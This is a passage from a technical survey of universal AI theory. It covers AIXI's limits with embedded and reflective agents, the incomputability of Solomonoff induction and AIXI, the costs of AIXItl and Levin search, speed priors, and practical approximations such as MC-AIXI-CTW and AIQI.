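These results hold for every agent with a certain structure, which testing a single system cannot show. They apply to a real system only if it has that structure, for instance if it makes far-sighted plans to maximise a reward signal. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that some experts don't expect approximations of AIXI to lead to human-level AI. They argue that studying the models is still worthwhile because it reveals problems that future systems may share.

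Orseau and Ring also studied environments that can alter an agent's memory, which AIXI's definition does not cover. They found that in some of these environments, a very simple agent that acts at random does better than the most intelligent possible deterministic agent.

### A world with AIXI in it

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent and its environment are two separate machines that exchange actions and percepts, and neither can read the other's working memory. Real agents are part of the world they act in, and other parts of that world can watch, copy or damage them.

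AIXI cannot represent a world that contains one or more agents like itself. Each of its hypotheses about the world is a program, and no program can reproduce AIXI's behaviour.

This undermines the guarantee that AIXI's predictions will become accurate, because the proof of Solomonoff's theorem assumes that the true source is on the list with some positive weight. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if all players in a repeated game satisfy it, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two AIXI agents playing each other do not satisfy it, so neither result applies to them.

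A game of rock-paper-scissors shows how the condition can fail. Suppose two players each consider three hypotheses about the other, "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". If both open with rock, each becomes certain that the other always plays rock, so both switch to paper. Each then sees a move to which it had assigned zero probability, and Bayes' rule can't give updated probabilities for the hypotheses.

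The players failed because each responded to what it saw, and neither had considered an opponent that did the same. Adding this responsive strategy to both lists doesn't solve the problem, because the best reply to the longer list may be a strategy not on it, and adding that one may change the best reply again. Even AIXI's infinitely long list does not include AIXI itself.

The objection is limited, because AIXI can model any other agent that is computable, including people if human brains are computable. It applies when AIXI meets an equally powerful agent or has to reason about itself as part of the world. A theory presented as describing the most general kind of intelligence should cover both cases.

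### Putting the agent on its own list

The theory needs a list of worlds that includes the agents who plan with that list. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved that a reflective oracle can exist mathematically. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that use the same oracle, such as whether such a machine will print a 1 with more than a given probability.

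A machine could ask the oracle whether the machine itself is more likely than not to print a 1, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. This seems to create a paradox. A reflective oracle avoids it by answering such borderline questions at random. If it says yes half the time, the machine prints a 1 half the time, so neither answer is wrong. Leike and others used reflective oracles in 2016 to define versions of AIXI that can include one another among their hypotheses.

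Those agents still treat themselves as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation by making each hypothesis a program for a whole universe, which produces the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent therefore has to predict its own behaviour too. The paper also introduces a new kind of oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which predicts universes whose inhabitants may be consulting the same predictor, and proves that such a predictor exists. Because the hypotheses now include the true universe, the agents' predictions about themselves and one another become accurate over time.

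An agent that predicts its own actions can also learn about others from them. Suppose two identical copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the standard analysis, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1. The embedded agent instead predicts what will happen given each action it might take. Its copy will make the same choice, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. With these payoffs, it would cooperate with any player it thought more than about 71 per cent likely to make the same choice as itself.

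The universal prior supports this kind of reasoning. Describing two copies of a 1,000-bit agent takes little more than 1,000 bits, because the program can use the same description twice. Universes with similar agents therefore tend to have shorter programs and more weight than universes with unrelated agents.

Evidential and causal decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it is rational to cooperate with a copy of oneself. Evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory counts only the choice's effects, and its proponents argue that one player's choice has no effect on the other's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes the evidential side, on the grounds that an agent inside the universe is not intervening from outside it. The argument for cooperation depends on which side is right, but the proof that agents can predict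 one another does not.

Accurate prediction also does not guarantee good behaviour. The agents settle into a state in which each acts well according to its own beliefs and sees nothing that contradicts them, but those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. A false belief can prevent the experiment that would correct it, as with the player who thinks machine B might destroy machine A. Being embedded can make this worse, because the agent may treat its own departure from routine as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. For any deterministic policy in any given environment, there are beliefs that would make the agent follow that policy. Adding random exploration can let the agent discover that its beliefs are false, but a random action can also leave it permanently unable to act.

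The construction makes strong assumptions too. All the agents must use the same oracle, so their agreement about one another is partly built in. With the reflective universal inductor, they must also share a prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning, but may assign arbitrary predictions to programs that never finish. Neither version settles how an agent could safely rewrite its own goals or decision procedure.

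The new agents are also no easier to run than AIXI, since they too are incomputable and have to consider incomputable universes as well as computable ones. Any approximation on a real computer would probably again exclude the true universe from the ones it considers, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves open how much of the benefit would remain.

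## Why neither can be run

Everyone in this debate accepts that no computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI. Computing their exact answers would require knowing which programs will ever finish, and no program can work that out in general. Limiting the length and running time of the programs they consider makes the answers computable, but even with very modest limits the calculation would take far too long.

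### Programs that may never finish

Solomonoff's M(x) adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with x. To calculate it exactly, a computer would have to identify those programs. A program that has already printed x counts, but one that has printed only half of x might print the rest a second from now or run forever without printing another bit.

Telling these cases apart is called the halting problem, and in 1936 Turing showed that no general method can solve it. Suppose a program H could always determine whether any given program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, runs forever if H predicts that D stops, and stops if H predicts that D runs forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. Many individual cases are easy, such as a program that just prints zeros forever, but computing the exact sum requires the right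 answer in every case.

In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) give a short proof that no program can compute M. If one could, it could be used to build a sequence that M predicts badly. At each position, the procedure computes M's probability that the next bit is 1, then writes 0 if that probability is above one half and 1 otherwise. M therefore never gives more than 50 per cent to the bit that comes next, and its probability for the first t bits is at most 2^(−t).

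But the builder is itself a program. If it is 1,000 bits long, it contributes 2^(−1000) to the probability M assigns to the sequence, however long the sequence grows. After 1,001 bits, that probability would have to be both at most 2^(−1001) and at least 2^(−1000), which is impossible.

The same construction works against any computable predictor. For each one, there is a computable sequence that it predicts no better than guessing would, but that Solomonoff induction would learn to predict. Any computable substitute for Solomonoff induction therefore lacks part of the original guarantee.

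### Approaching the answer from below

A computer can still approximate M(x) from below. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for another step each, then the first three, and so on, so that every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. Whenever a program prints x, the computer adds that program's weight to a running total. The total never falls and never exceeds M(x), and it eventually gets arbitrarily close to it.

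But nobody can tell how close the total is to M(x). If it has reached 0.03, the true value might be 0.03001 or 0.3, depending on what the unfinished programs do. If the computer also had an upper limit that came down to M(x), it could stop once the two were close enough, and so compute M(x) to any accuracy. Leike and Hutter's proof rules this out. Kolmogorov complexity has the reverse problem. Any program that prints x gives an upper limit on K(x), but a shorter program that will also print x may still be running.

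Predictions are harder to approximate than M(x) itself, because a prediction is a ratio of two such totals. Suppose the programs found so far have a total weight of 0.03 for x, of which 0.02 belongs to programs that print a 1 next. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 67 per cent. If the computer now finds a program of weight 0.03 that prints x followed by a 0, the estimate drops to 0.02/0.06, or 33 per cent. Programs found later could raise it again. The estimates eventually settle on the right value, but there is no way to tell when they have.

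### Degrees of incomputability

Some incomputable problems are further from being computable than others. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) measure how far using the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks questions by how many alternating uses of "there is" and "for every" are needed to state them. Saying that a program stops means that there is a step at which it stops, and a computer can confirm this by running the program. Saying that it stops on every input adds a "for every", since there must be such a step for every input. Running the program can't confirm this, because there is always another input to try.

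Leike and Hutter treat limit computability as the important boundary. A quantity is limit computable if some program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. One can stop the program at any time and use its latest guess, without knowing whether it has run long enough. If a quantity is not limit computable, an ordinary computer cannot reliably approach the answer even if it runs forever. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent that is not limit computable would be useless as a guide to practical research.

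Both the plain and the normalised versions of Solomonoff's predictions fall within the boundary. A variant that counts only programs that go on printing forever falls outside it, at least for some choices of universal machine, because a program might still stop however long it has been printing.

AIXI is harder to approximate than Solomonoff induction because it has to choose an action. If two actions tie for the highest value, the estimates of their values may keep overtaking each other, so the recommended action could switch back and forth forever. No finite calculation can establish that the two values are exactly equal.

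The original definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon also has a flaw that adds to the difficulty of computing it. It counts rewards only in histories that continue forever, although some of the programs on AIXI's list stop producing percepts. In an example from *On the Computability of AIXI*, one action earns a reward of 1, and then the world ends. The other earns a tiny reward, and the world continues forever with no more rewards. An agent following the original definition takes the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter recommend a corrected definition that counts every reward received.

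With the original definition and an infinite horizon, exact AIXI is beyond limit computability for at least some universal machines. With the corrected definition, it is at most one level above limit computability. Leike and Hutter state in their abstract, without qualification, that AIXI is not limit computable, but for the corrected version they prove a weaker lower bound, which is that exact AIXI's choices would solve the halting problem for some universal machines.

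They also prove that AIXI is not computable for any universal machine. The proof uses an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 in every later cycle once the agent does anything else. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so AIXI would include it among the environments it considers. AIXI would come to expect almost no reward from its usual behaviour, while a different action might bring much more. It would then have to act differently from AIXI, which is a contradiction.

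If an agent only has to come within a fixed margin of the best possible expected reward, ties no longer matter. With the corrected definition, such an agent is limit computable even with an infinite horizon, though it may still not be computable. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which any agent within 1/9 of the optimum would have to solve the halting problem.

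The construction gives a large weight to a world in which the agent faces a coded question about whether a certain program stops. One action earns 1/2 in every later cycle, while the other earns 1 in every later cycle if the program stops and ends the world if it doesn't. The right choice is better by at least 1/8, so an agent within 1/9 of the optimum must always choose correctly, and its actions would reveal the answer to the halting problem. This result depends on a specially chosen machine, so it does not show that near-optimal behaviour is incomputable for every machine.

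An agent that already knows the true, computable environment can compute near-optimal behaviour if later rewards are discounted at a computable rate. It can ignore rewards too distant to matter and search through the rest. Planning ahead is therefore not enough to make near-optimal behaviour incomputable. The extra difficulty comes from AIXI's uncertainty about which of infinitely many worlds it is in.

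### AIXItl and its proofs

Hutter's computable alternative, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per decision. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* rejects the obvious way to build it, which is to apply these limits to the programs that describe possible worlds and then search as AIXI does, because the resulting agent would be guaranteed to beat only other agents that search exhaustively. In chess, exhaustive search within a reasonable time plays very badly.

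AIXItl instead uses programs that choose actions. These can work in any way, so if l and t are large enough, they include selective chess programs and anything else an engineer might write. AIXItl runs them all. Each program outputs a recommended action and a prediction of how much reward it will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

If claims went unchecked, a program that always claimed a reward of a million would win every time. AIXItl therefore admits a program only if there is a proof that its claim never exceeds the reward expected from it under AIXI's prior. Nobody can compute that expected reward exactly, but it can be approximated from below, so a program can claim a provable lower bound.

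The procedure has four steps:

1. Write out every string of a chosen length, l_P bits, and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program for up to t steps. If a program has not answered by then, set its claim to zero.
4. Take the action with the highest claim, observe the result and go back to step 3.

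Suppose two programs survive the first two steps. The first has a claimed reward of 3 and would actually earn 4, while the second has a claimed reward of 2 and would earn 9. AIXItl follows the first because it cannot determine what either would earn. It is therefore guaranteed only to justify a claim at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges that AIXItl's test for programs could exclude good ones. A program might choose well but take unreasonably long to justify its choices, or it might never overrate itself but have no short proof of this. AIXItl can also switch programs at any time, so the new program may have to continue a plan it would never have started, like a chess player taking over someone else's game.

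### What the limits cost

AIXItl's computing time per decision is of order t × 2^l, because it runs about 2^l programs for t steps each. With l set to 100 bits, there are 1.3 × 10^30 programs. A computer that could run 10^18 of them every second would need about 40,000 years for each decision. Yet 100 bits is less than half the length of Legg's one-line C program for printing 1s, which takes up 224 bits.

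There are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of ordinary text. Seth Lloyd estimated in *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002) that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations in its history. Even at one operation per program, a single decision would take more than 10^180 such universes.

Faster computers help very little, because each extra bit of program length doubles the work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, the maximum program length AIXItl could consider would grow by about 3.3 bits a year. Going from 100 bits to 1,000 would take around 270 years, if such growth could continue that long.

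The search for proofs takes even longer, on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, although AIXItl does it only once. A proof about a program has to include a description of that program, so l_P is typically much larger than l. If the proofs were 1,000 bits long, checking them all would take about 10^307 steps before AIXItl made its first decision.

AIXI's planning would take far too much computation even if the agent already had the right beliefs about the world. An agent with 4 possible actions and 16 possible percepts has 64 possibilities in each cycle, which gives 64^10, or about 10^18, branches over 10 cycles. A computer that examined 10^18 branches a second would finish in about a second, but 20 cycles would take it about 42 billion years. Sixteen percepts is also very few, since a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions. If the agent also had to consult every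 100-bit description of the world on each branch, the 10-cycle search would take about 10^48 evaluations.

These figures are the running times of particular procedures, and they don't prove that every method must be as slow. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests choosing and checking programs more cleverly than by listing them all, but Hutter thinks removing the factor of 2^l without losing universality would almost certainly be very difficult. He still regards reducing artificial intelligence to questions about computation as progress. He also accepts that a practical system should have special-purpose algorithms from the beginning to make the computation manageable.

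### Optimal up to a constant

Several other methods are guaranteed to be nearly as fast as the best possible program, even though nobody knows what that program is. But each guarantee includes an overhead too large for the method to be practical as a general method.

Levin search, published by Leonid Levin in 1973, applies to problems whose answers are easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a large number may be hard, for example, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives each program of L bits a fraction 2^(−L) of the computing time, and stops when one of them produces an answer that passes the check. If some program of L bits solves the problem, Levin search takes at most 2^L times as long as running that program and checking its answer.

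*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simpler version by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. Program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, program 3 on every second step still remaining after that, and so on. The schedule begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Each program gets a fixed share of the time, half that of the program before it.

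The factor 2^L does not depend on the size of the problem. If the best program takes 3,600 times as long to factorise a larger number, the time limit for Levin search also rises by a factor of about 3,600. Computer scientists therefore call Levin search optimal up to a constant factor. But if the best program is 100 bits long and takes one second, Levin search is only guaranteed to finish within about 4 × 10^22 years. *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms*, an earlier version of Hutter's paper, notes that Levin search has nevertheless solved some rather difficult machine learning problems. This is possible when a very short program solves the problem.

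Hutter's own algorithm replaces the huge factor with 5. It starts with a program that is known to be correct but may be slow, and divides the computer's time among three tasks:

- A tenth of the time goes to listing all possible proofs and looking for one that shows that some other program always gives the same answers within a stated time limit.
- Another tenth goes to calculating those time limits for the current input.
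- The remaining 80 per cent goes to running whichever program has the lowest time limit so far. It runs for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, and each attempt starts afresh with the best program known at that point.

Suppose that an undiscovered program p solves the problem within a provable time limit t(x) on input x. Hutter proves that his algorithm takes at most

5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

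where d and c depend on p but not on x. For example, the standard method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about 2n³ operations. If there is a method that takes about n² log n, with a proof that it works and a time limit that is quick to calculate, Hutter's algorithm will take only about five times as long on large enough tables, even if nobody ever discovers that method.

The drawback is the size of c, which covers the search for the proof. For a proof of ℓ bits, c is about 40 × 2^(ℓ+1) multiplied by a term that grows like ℓ². For a 1,000-bit proof, c is about 10^309 steps. On any input of practical size, the original program would almost certainly finish long before the search found anything useful. Hutter's algorithm would then have only run the original program, up to about five times more slowly than running it directly.

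Hutter calls these constants tremendous and suggests reading his result partly as a warning about the standard notation for running times, which ignores even constants as large as 10^42. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* says that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense in this universe. It compares such guarantees to telling the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre final that he was only a constant factor slower than the winner. It also reports that Hutter found a way to bring the factor of 5 as close to 1 as desired, but this does not remove the additive term.

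The algorithm also needs an exact statement of the problem. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) uses "well-defined" for problems whose solutions have formal proofs of correctness and provable time limits that are quick to compute. Hutter says his theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems, which seem to include driving a car.

### Giving weight to speed

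Encryption shows most clearly that AIXI takes no account of computing time. In the widely used RSA system, anyone who can find the two prime factors of a public number can read the secret messages. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that AIXI would need very little information to learn to do this, because "find the factors, then decrypt" is a short program. RSA's security depends on that program taking too long to run, but running time has no effect on the weight a program gets in the universal prior.

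Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior gives less weight to slow programs as well as to long ones. Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter proposed a variant in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) that weights each program by 2^(−length) divided by the number of steps it takes to print the sequence. Suppose one program has 100 bits and takes 2^40 steps, while another has 120 bits and takes 2^10 steps. The universal prior favours the shorter program by a factor of about a million. The variant gives them weights of 2^(−140) and 2^(−130), so it favours the faster one by a factor of about a thousand.

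This change makes the sum computable by supplying the upper limit that M lacks. Programs that take more than a million steps can together add at most one millionth to the total, so a computer can stop after a million steps and the remaining error will be no larger than that.

The calculation is still very slow, because the probabilities are tiny. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, and their probabilities add up to at most one, so most have a probability of around 2^(−100) or less. To get the error below that, the computer would have to run programs for more than 10^30 steps. Filan, Leike and Hutter showed that their version can be computed in doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. They also showed that no method can compute it in polynomial time (time limited by a fixed power of the length).

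Prediction based on a speed prior has a narrower guarantee than Solomonoff induction. The guarantee covers only sources whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time, which excludes many computable sources. Genewein and colleagues (2026) still describe versions of AIXI based on a speed prior as impractical.

### Hard planning problems and ordinary ones

Planning can be hard even when the agent knows exactly how its environment works. Leike and Hutter cite results for several such cases. In one, the agent can always see the complete state of the world, and it can find the best plan in time that grows as a power of the number of possible states. That is manageable for a small board game but not for a panel of 100 on-off switches, which has 2^100 states.

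Planning becomes harder when part of the state is hidden. Deciding whether any plan over a limited number of steps has an expected reward above a given threshold is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory limited by a power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest of these problems take exponential time, but nobody has proved it. With no limit on the number of steps, some versions are undecidable, so no program can answer them in every case, and AIXI's environments are more general than the ones in these problems.

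Beliefs about which problems need exponential time may also change. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026. This hypothesis is a widely used assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponential time in the worst case. Even a correct refutation would not by itself show that PSPACE-complete planning problems are easy.

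All these results are about the worst case. They show that no method can be fast on every problem of a certain kind, but not how many of the problems people actually meet are hard. Suppose a door opens only when 100 switches are in the right positions. If nothing happens until all are right, finding the combination could take 2^100 attempts. If each switch has a lamp that lights up when that switch is right, it takes at most 100 flips. A hardness result for switch puzzles in general would be true because of the puzzles without lamps, but it would not matter to someone whose puzzles all had them.

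Genewein and colleagues also note, in discussing the limits on advanced AI, that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computation than the worst-case limits suggest. Modern chess programs are an example.

But ordinary cases can also be hard. RSA keys are made from randomly chosen primes, and the system is useful only because factorising a typical key appears to be hard. A theorem about the hardness of planning in general cannot show whether driving a car or learning a language is more like the switches with lamps or breaking an RSA key.

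## The view that general learning and more computation can approach the ideal

People who hold this view treat AIXI as an ideal to approach. They expect a method that considers more possible worlds, weighs them more accurately and plans further ahead to behave more like AIXI and succeed at more kinds of problem. They would therefore build a capable machine by choosing methods that work on any kind of data and giving them as much computation as possible.

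Genewein and colleagues point out that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and provably improve with more computation, so a small part of the claim is already established. The rest depends on whether practical methods can do much better than brute force, which gains very little from faster computers.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known historical argument for this view is Richard Sutton's short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation outperform the alternatives in the end, and by a large margin. Researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but the gains level off while computation keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a simpler method that can use the extra computation performs better.

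One of his examples is chess, where Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by searching deeply, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract from the 1970s onwards. In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features replaced programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes specified by their designers.

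Sutton named search and learning as the methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows. Search corresponds to AIXI's planner and learning to its predictor, although Sutton argued from history rather than from AIXI.

Sutton's examples are less clear-cut than his conclusion. Deep Blue ran on chips designed for chess and scored positions using rules that chess experts had helped to tune. Vision networks usually have a built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. Chess and Go also have exact rules, so a program can generate as much practice as it needs, which is not true of surgery or diplomacy. Progress has also depended on better algorithms as well as cheaper computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improvements provide about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, while better algorithms cut the computation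 needed for a given level of performance to about a third. Those algorithmic gains came mostly from many small changes. They are compatible with Sutton's lesson if the changes improved general methods, but they mean that human ingenuity has mattered at least as much as cheaper chips.

The best evidence for Sutton's view has come since he wrote. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements of large AI models, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Nobody built a theory of fluid flow into these models by hand. But general methods could keep outperforming specialised ones for reasons unrelated to AIXI. Connecting their success to AIXI requires a practical method that has some of the ideal's properties.

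### An agent derived from AIXI's equation

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, keeps the form of AIXI's equation but replaces the two parts that nobody can compute. It uses context tree weighting (CTW) instead of the sum over all programs, and Monte Carlo search, which samples possible futures at random, instead of a full search through them.

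CTW averages over prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent bits. A small tree might use only the last bit, with separate counts of what has followed a 0 and what has followed a 1. A larger tree can use more bits, and the number it uses can depend on their values. If the bits it uses have previously been followed by *a* zeros and *b* ones, the tree predicts that the next bit will be a 1 with probability (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

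There are 5 such trees with a depth of at most two, 677 with a depth of at most four, and more than 10^180 with a depth of at most ten. As in Solomonoff induction, each tree has a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is that of a short code describing the tree's shape. Adding up so many trees one at a time would be hopeless, but they share most of their parts. At each node, CTW averages two options, which are to stop there and use the node's own counts, or to look one bit further back:

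P(node) = ½ × (probability from the node's counts) + ½ × P(branch for 0) × P(branch for 1)

Here P is the probability of all the bits that have arrived at that node. Working from the bottom of the tree to the top gives exactly the weighted sum over every tree. A new bit affects only the nodes on one path, so with a maximum depth of 96, CTW updates 97 nodes. The time per update grows in proportion to the depth, although the number of trees grows far faster than exponentially.

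With a maximum depth of one, there are only two trees, each with a starting weight of one half. One ignores the past and the other uses the last bit. Suppose the sequence starts with a 0 and continues 1010. The tree that ignores the past gives those four bits a probability of 3/128. In the sequence, a 1 follows a 0 twice and a 0 follows a 1 twice, so the tree that uses the last bit gives them 9/64, which is six times as much. It gives a probability of 5/6 that the next bit is a 1, while the tree that ignores the past gives 1/2. The average, with six times as much weight on the tree that uses the last bit, is about 79 per cent.

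To plan, the agent uses these predictions to simulate possible futures. It simulates taking an action, draws a percept at random from the model's probabilities, and repeats this up to a fixed horizon of 2 to 12 cycles, then adds up the rewards. After hundreds or thousands of simulations, it has an average total reward for each possible first action. It spends more simulations on the actions that look best so far, but still tries the others occasionally. With enough simulations, the averages converge on the values that a full search would give.

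### What the agent learned to play

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and one large one, and it started each without knowing the rules. The table shows what it needed for optimal or nearly optimal play on the small problems. The reward scales differ, so scores are not comparable between rows.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward per cycle |
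|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze of four identical-looking cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

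In the tiger problem, one door hides a tiger (a reward of −100) and the other a pot of gold (+10). Listening has a reward of −1 and reveals the correct door 85 per cent of the time. In the extended version, the agent must stand up before it can open a door, but it can hear the tiger only while sitting. Kuhn poker uses a deck of three cards, and the best possible average reward against an opponent who plays perfectly is 1/18, or about 0.056.

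The agent matched or beat two rival general-purpose learners on every small problem where a comparison was possible. One program with one learning rule handled mazes, noisy observations and card games, as the theory predicts. But it learned slowly. It played half a million cycles of tic-tac-toe, which is at least tens of thousands of games, against an opponent that moved at random. It also played five million cycles of Kuhn poker, a game that a person can learn in a few minutes.

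The tests also show more about learning than about planning. Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a much simpler planner that tries each first action and then acts at random. The scores barely changed, except in the extended tiger problem, where the score fell from 3.97 to −0.97. They attribute the generally small changes to their modest test problems, in which an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead.

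The large problem was a version of Pac-Man with restricted vision. The agent moved through a 17 × 17 maze, eating pellets and avoiding four ghosts. It received only 16 bits of observation per cycle, covering the adjacent walls, any ghosts or food in a straight line of sight, whether food was close enough to smell, and whether a power pill was active. It earned 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught. The game has about 10^60 possible states, so planning would be difficult even for an agent that knew the rules.

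The agent performed better with more experience and with more simulations per decision. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in view. Veness and colleagues saw the steady improvement as a reason for optimism about larger computers.

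### A different ideal at the end of the road

More computation improves this agent but doesn't turn it into AIXI. For example, a suffix tree of depth 96 can't learn the sequence 1 01 001 0001 and so on, in which each 1 comes after one more 0 than the last. A very short program prints this sequence, so Solomonoff induction's total error on it is small. But once the gaps are longer than 96 zeros, the tree has the same context at every position past the 96th zero, and it will fail to predict every later 1. A deeper tree doesn't solve the problem, because each gap is longer than all the earlier ones and the tree has no way to represent "one more than last time".

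The agent's guarantees cover environments in which the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles, in a way that never changes. Veness and colleagues prove that the average squared error of the agent's predictions shrinks to zero in such environments. The total squared error can still grow with the logarithm of time, whereas Solomonoff induction's total stays below a fixed limit. They also argue that the agent's behaviour approaches the optimum in these environments if no mistake is permanent, but they acknowledge that this argument isn't completely rigorous.

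They name two main limitations. The agent needs an impractical amount of experience if only a large tree can predict its environment, so it is unrealistic to expect it to handle real-world images or sound. AIXI's way of deciding when to explore also takes too much computation unless the horizon is very short. The agent therefore explores by acting at random, often at first and less often later, which is a heuristic of the kind the theory was supposed to replace.

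The list of hypotheses can be extended, however, by averaging two weighted collections of models into one that covers everything in both. If each gets half the weight, the combined predictor loses at most one bit to the better of the two over an entire sequence. For example, a collection of models that count could be added to handle growing gaps. This supports the view that general learning can move towards the ideal, because every addition widens the guarantee and requires only a little more data. But somebody has to think of the additions, and few collections have a computational shortcut as efficient as the one for suffix trees.

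### Moving the work from planning to prediction

MC-AIXI-CTW normally chooses the later actions in its simulated futures at random. Veness and colleagues also tried a version that learned to predict which actions its own search would choose and used those predictions in the simulations instead. This improved its play in the cheese maze and in the other problems they tried.

Self-AIXI, the 2023 variant that plans only one step ahead, takes this idea much further. It learns a model of its environment and a model of its own behaviour. For each possible action, it estimates how much reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as it usually does, and it chooses the action with the highest estimate. Its usual behaviour therefore improves. Its model of itself then updates to match, so the next estimates assume better future actions, and these repeated improvements substitute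 for a deep search.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the doubtful assumptions from the optimality proof by making the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. They prove that this version's expected reward eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best possible. The margin depends on how often the agent acts at random.

Their own agent, AIQI, also drops the model of the environment. For each action it could take now, it predicts only its return, the total reward over a fixed number of coming steps, rather than what it will see. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The return can't be known right away. With a horizon of four steps, the agent doesn't know the return from step 1 until step 4 is over. AIQI handles this with several predictors that take turns. One learns from the returns at steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, another from those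 at steps 2, 6 and 10, and each return is complete by the time its predictor needs it.

Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's expected future reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the optimum in every environment that meets their conditions. AIXI doesn't have this property for small margins, because no deterministic agent does. AIQI never stops exploring, whereas AIXI can stop too early.

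Here, "optimum" means the best that any policy could do from the agent's current situation, not from the beginning. An agent that has entered the hell of the earlier example meets this standard, since no policy could earn anything from there. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the agent may take to become good. It requires the agent's list of predictors to include one that correctly predicts the agent's own returns. The known way to guarantee this uses a reflective oracle, so the ideal version of AIQI is no easier to run than AIXI.

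Dropping the model has another drawback when the agent learns by watching someone else. Suppose a task consists of a series of button presses. Pressing button 1 every time earns 1, starting with button 1 and later pressing a different button earns nothing, and starting with any other button earns 0.2. A demonstrator who starts with button 1 finishes correctly only a tenth of the time. AIQI learns from the demonstrations that starting with button 1 earns 0.1 on average, so it chooses another button to earn 0.2. Its estimate for button 1 reflects the demonstrator's later mistakes, which AIQI could avoid. An agent with a model of the task could work out that pressing button 1 throughout earns 1. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way, whereas AIXI succeeds from any record of past behaviour that would allow some policy to succeed.

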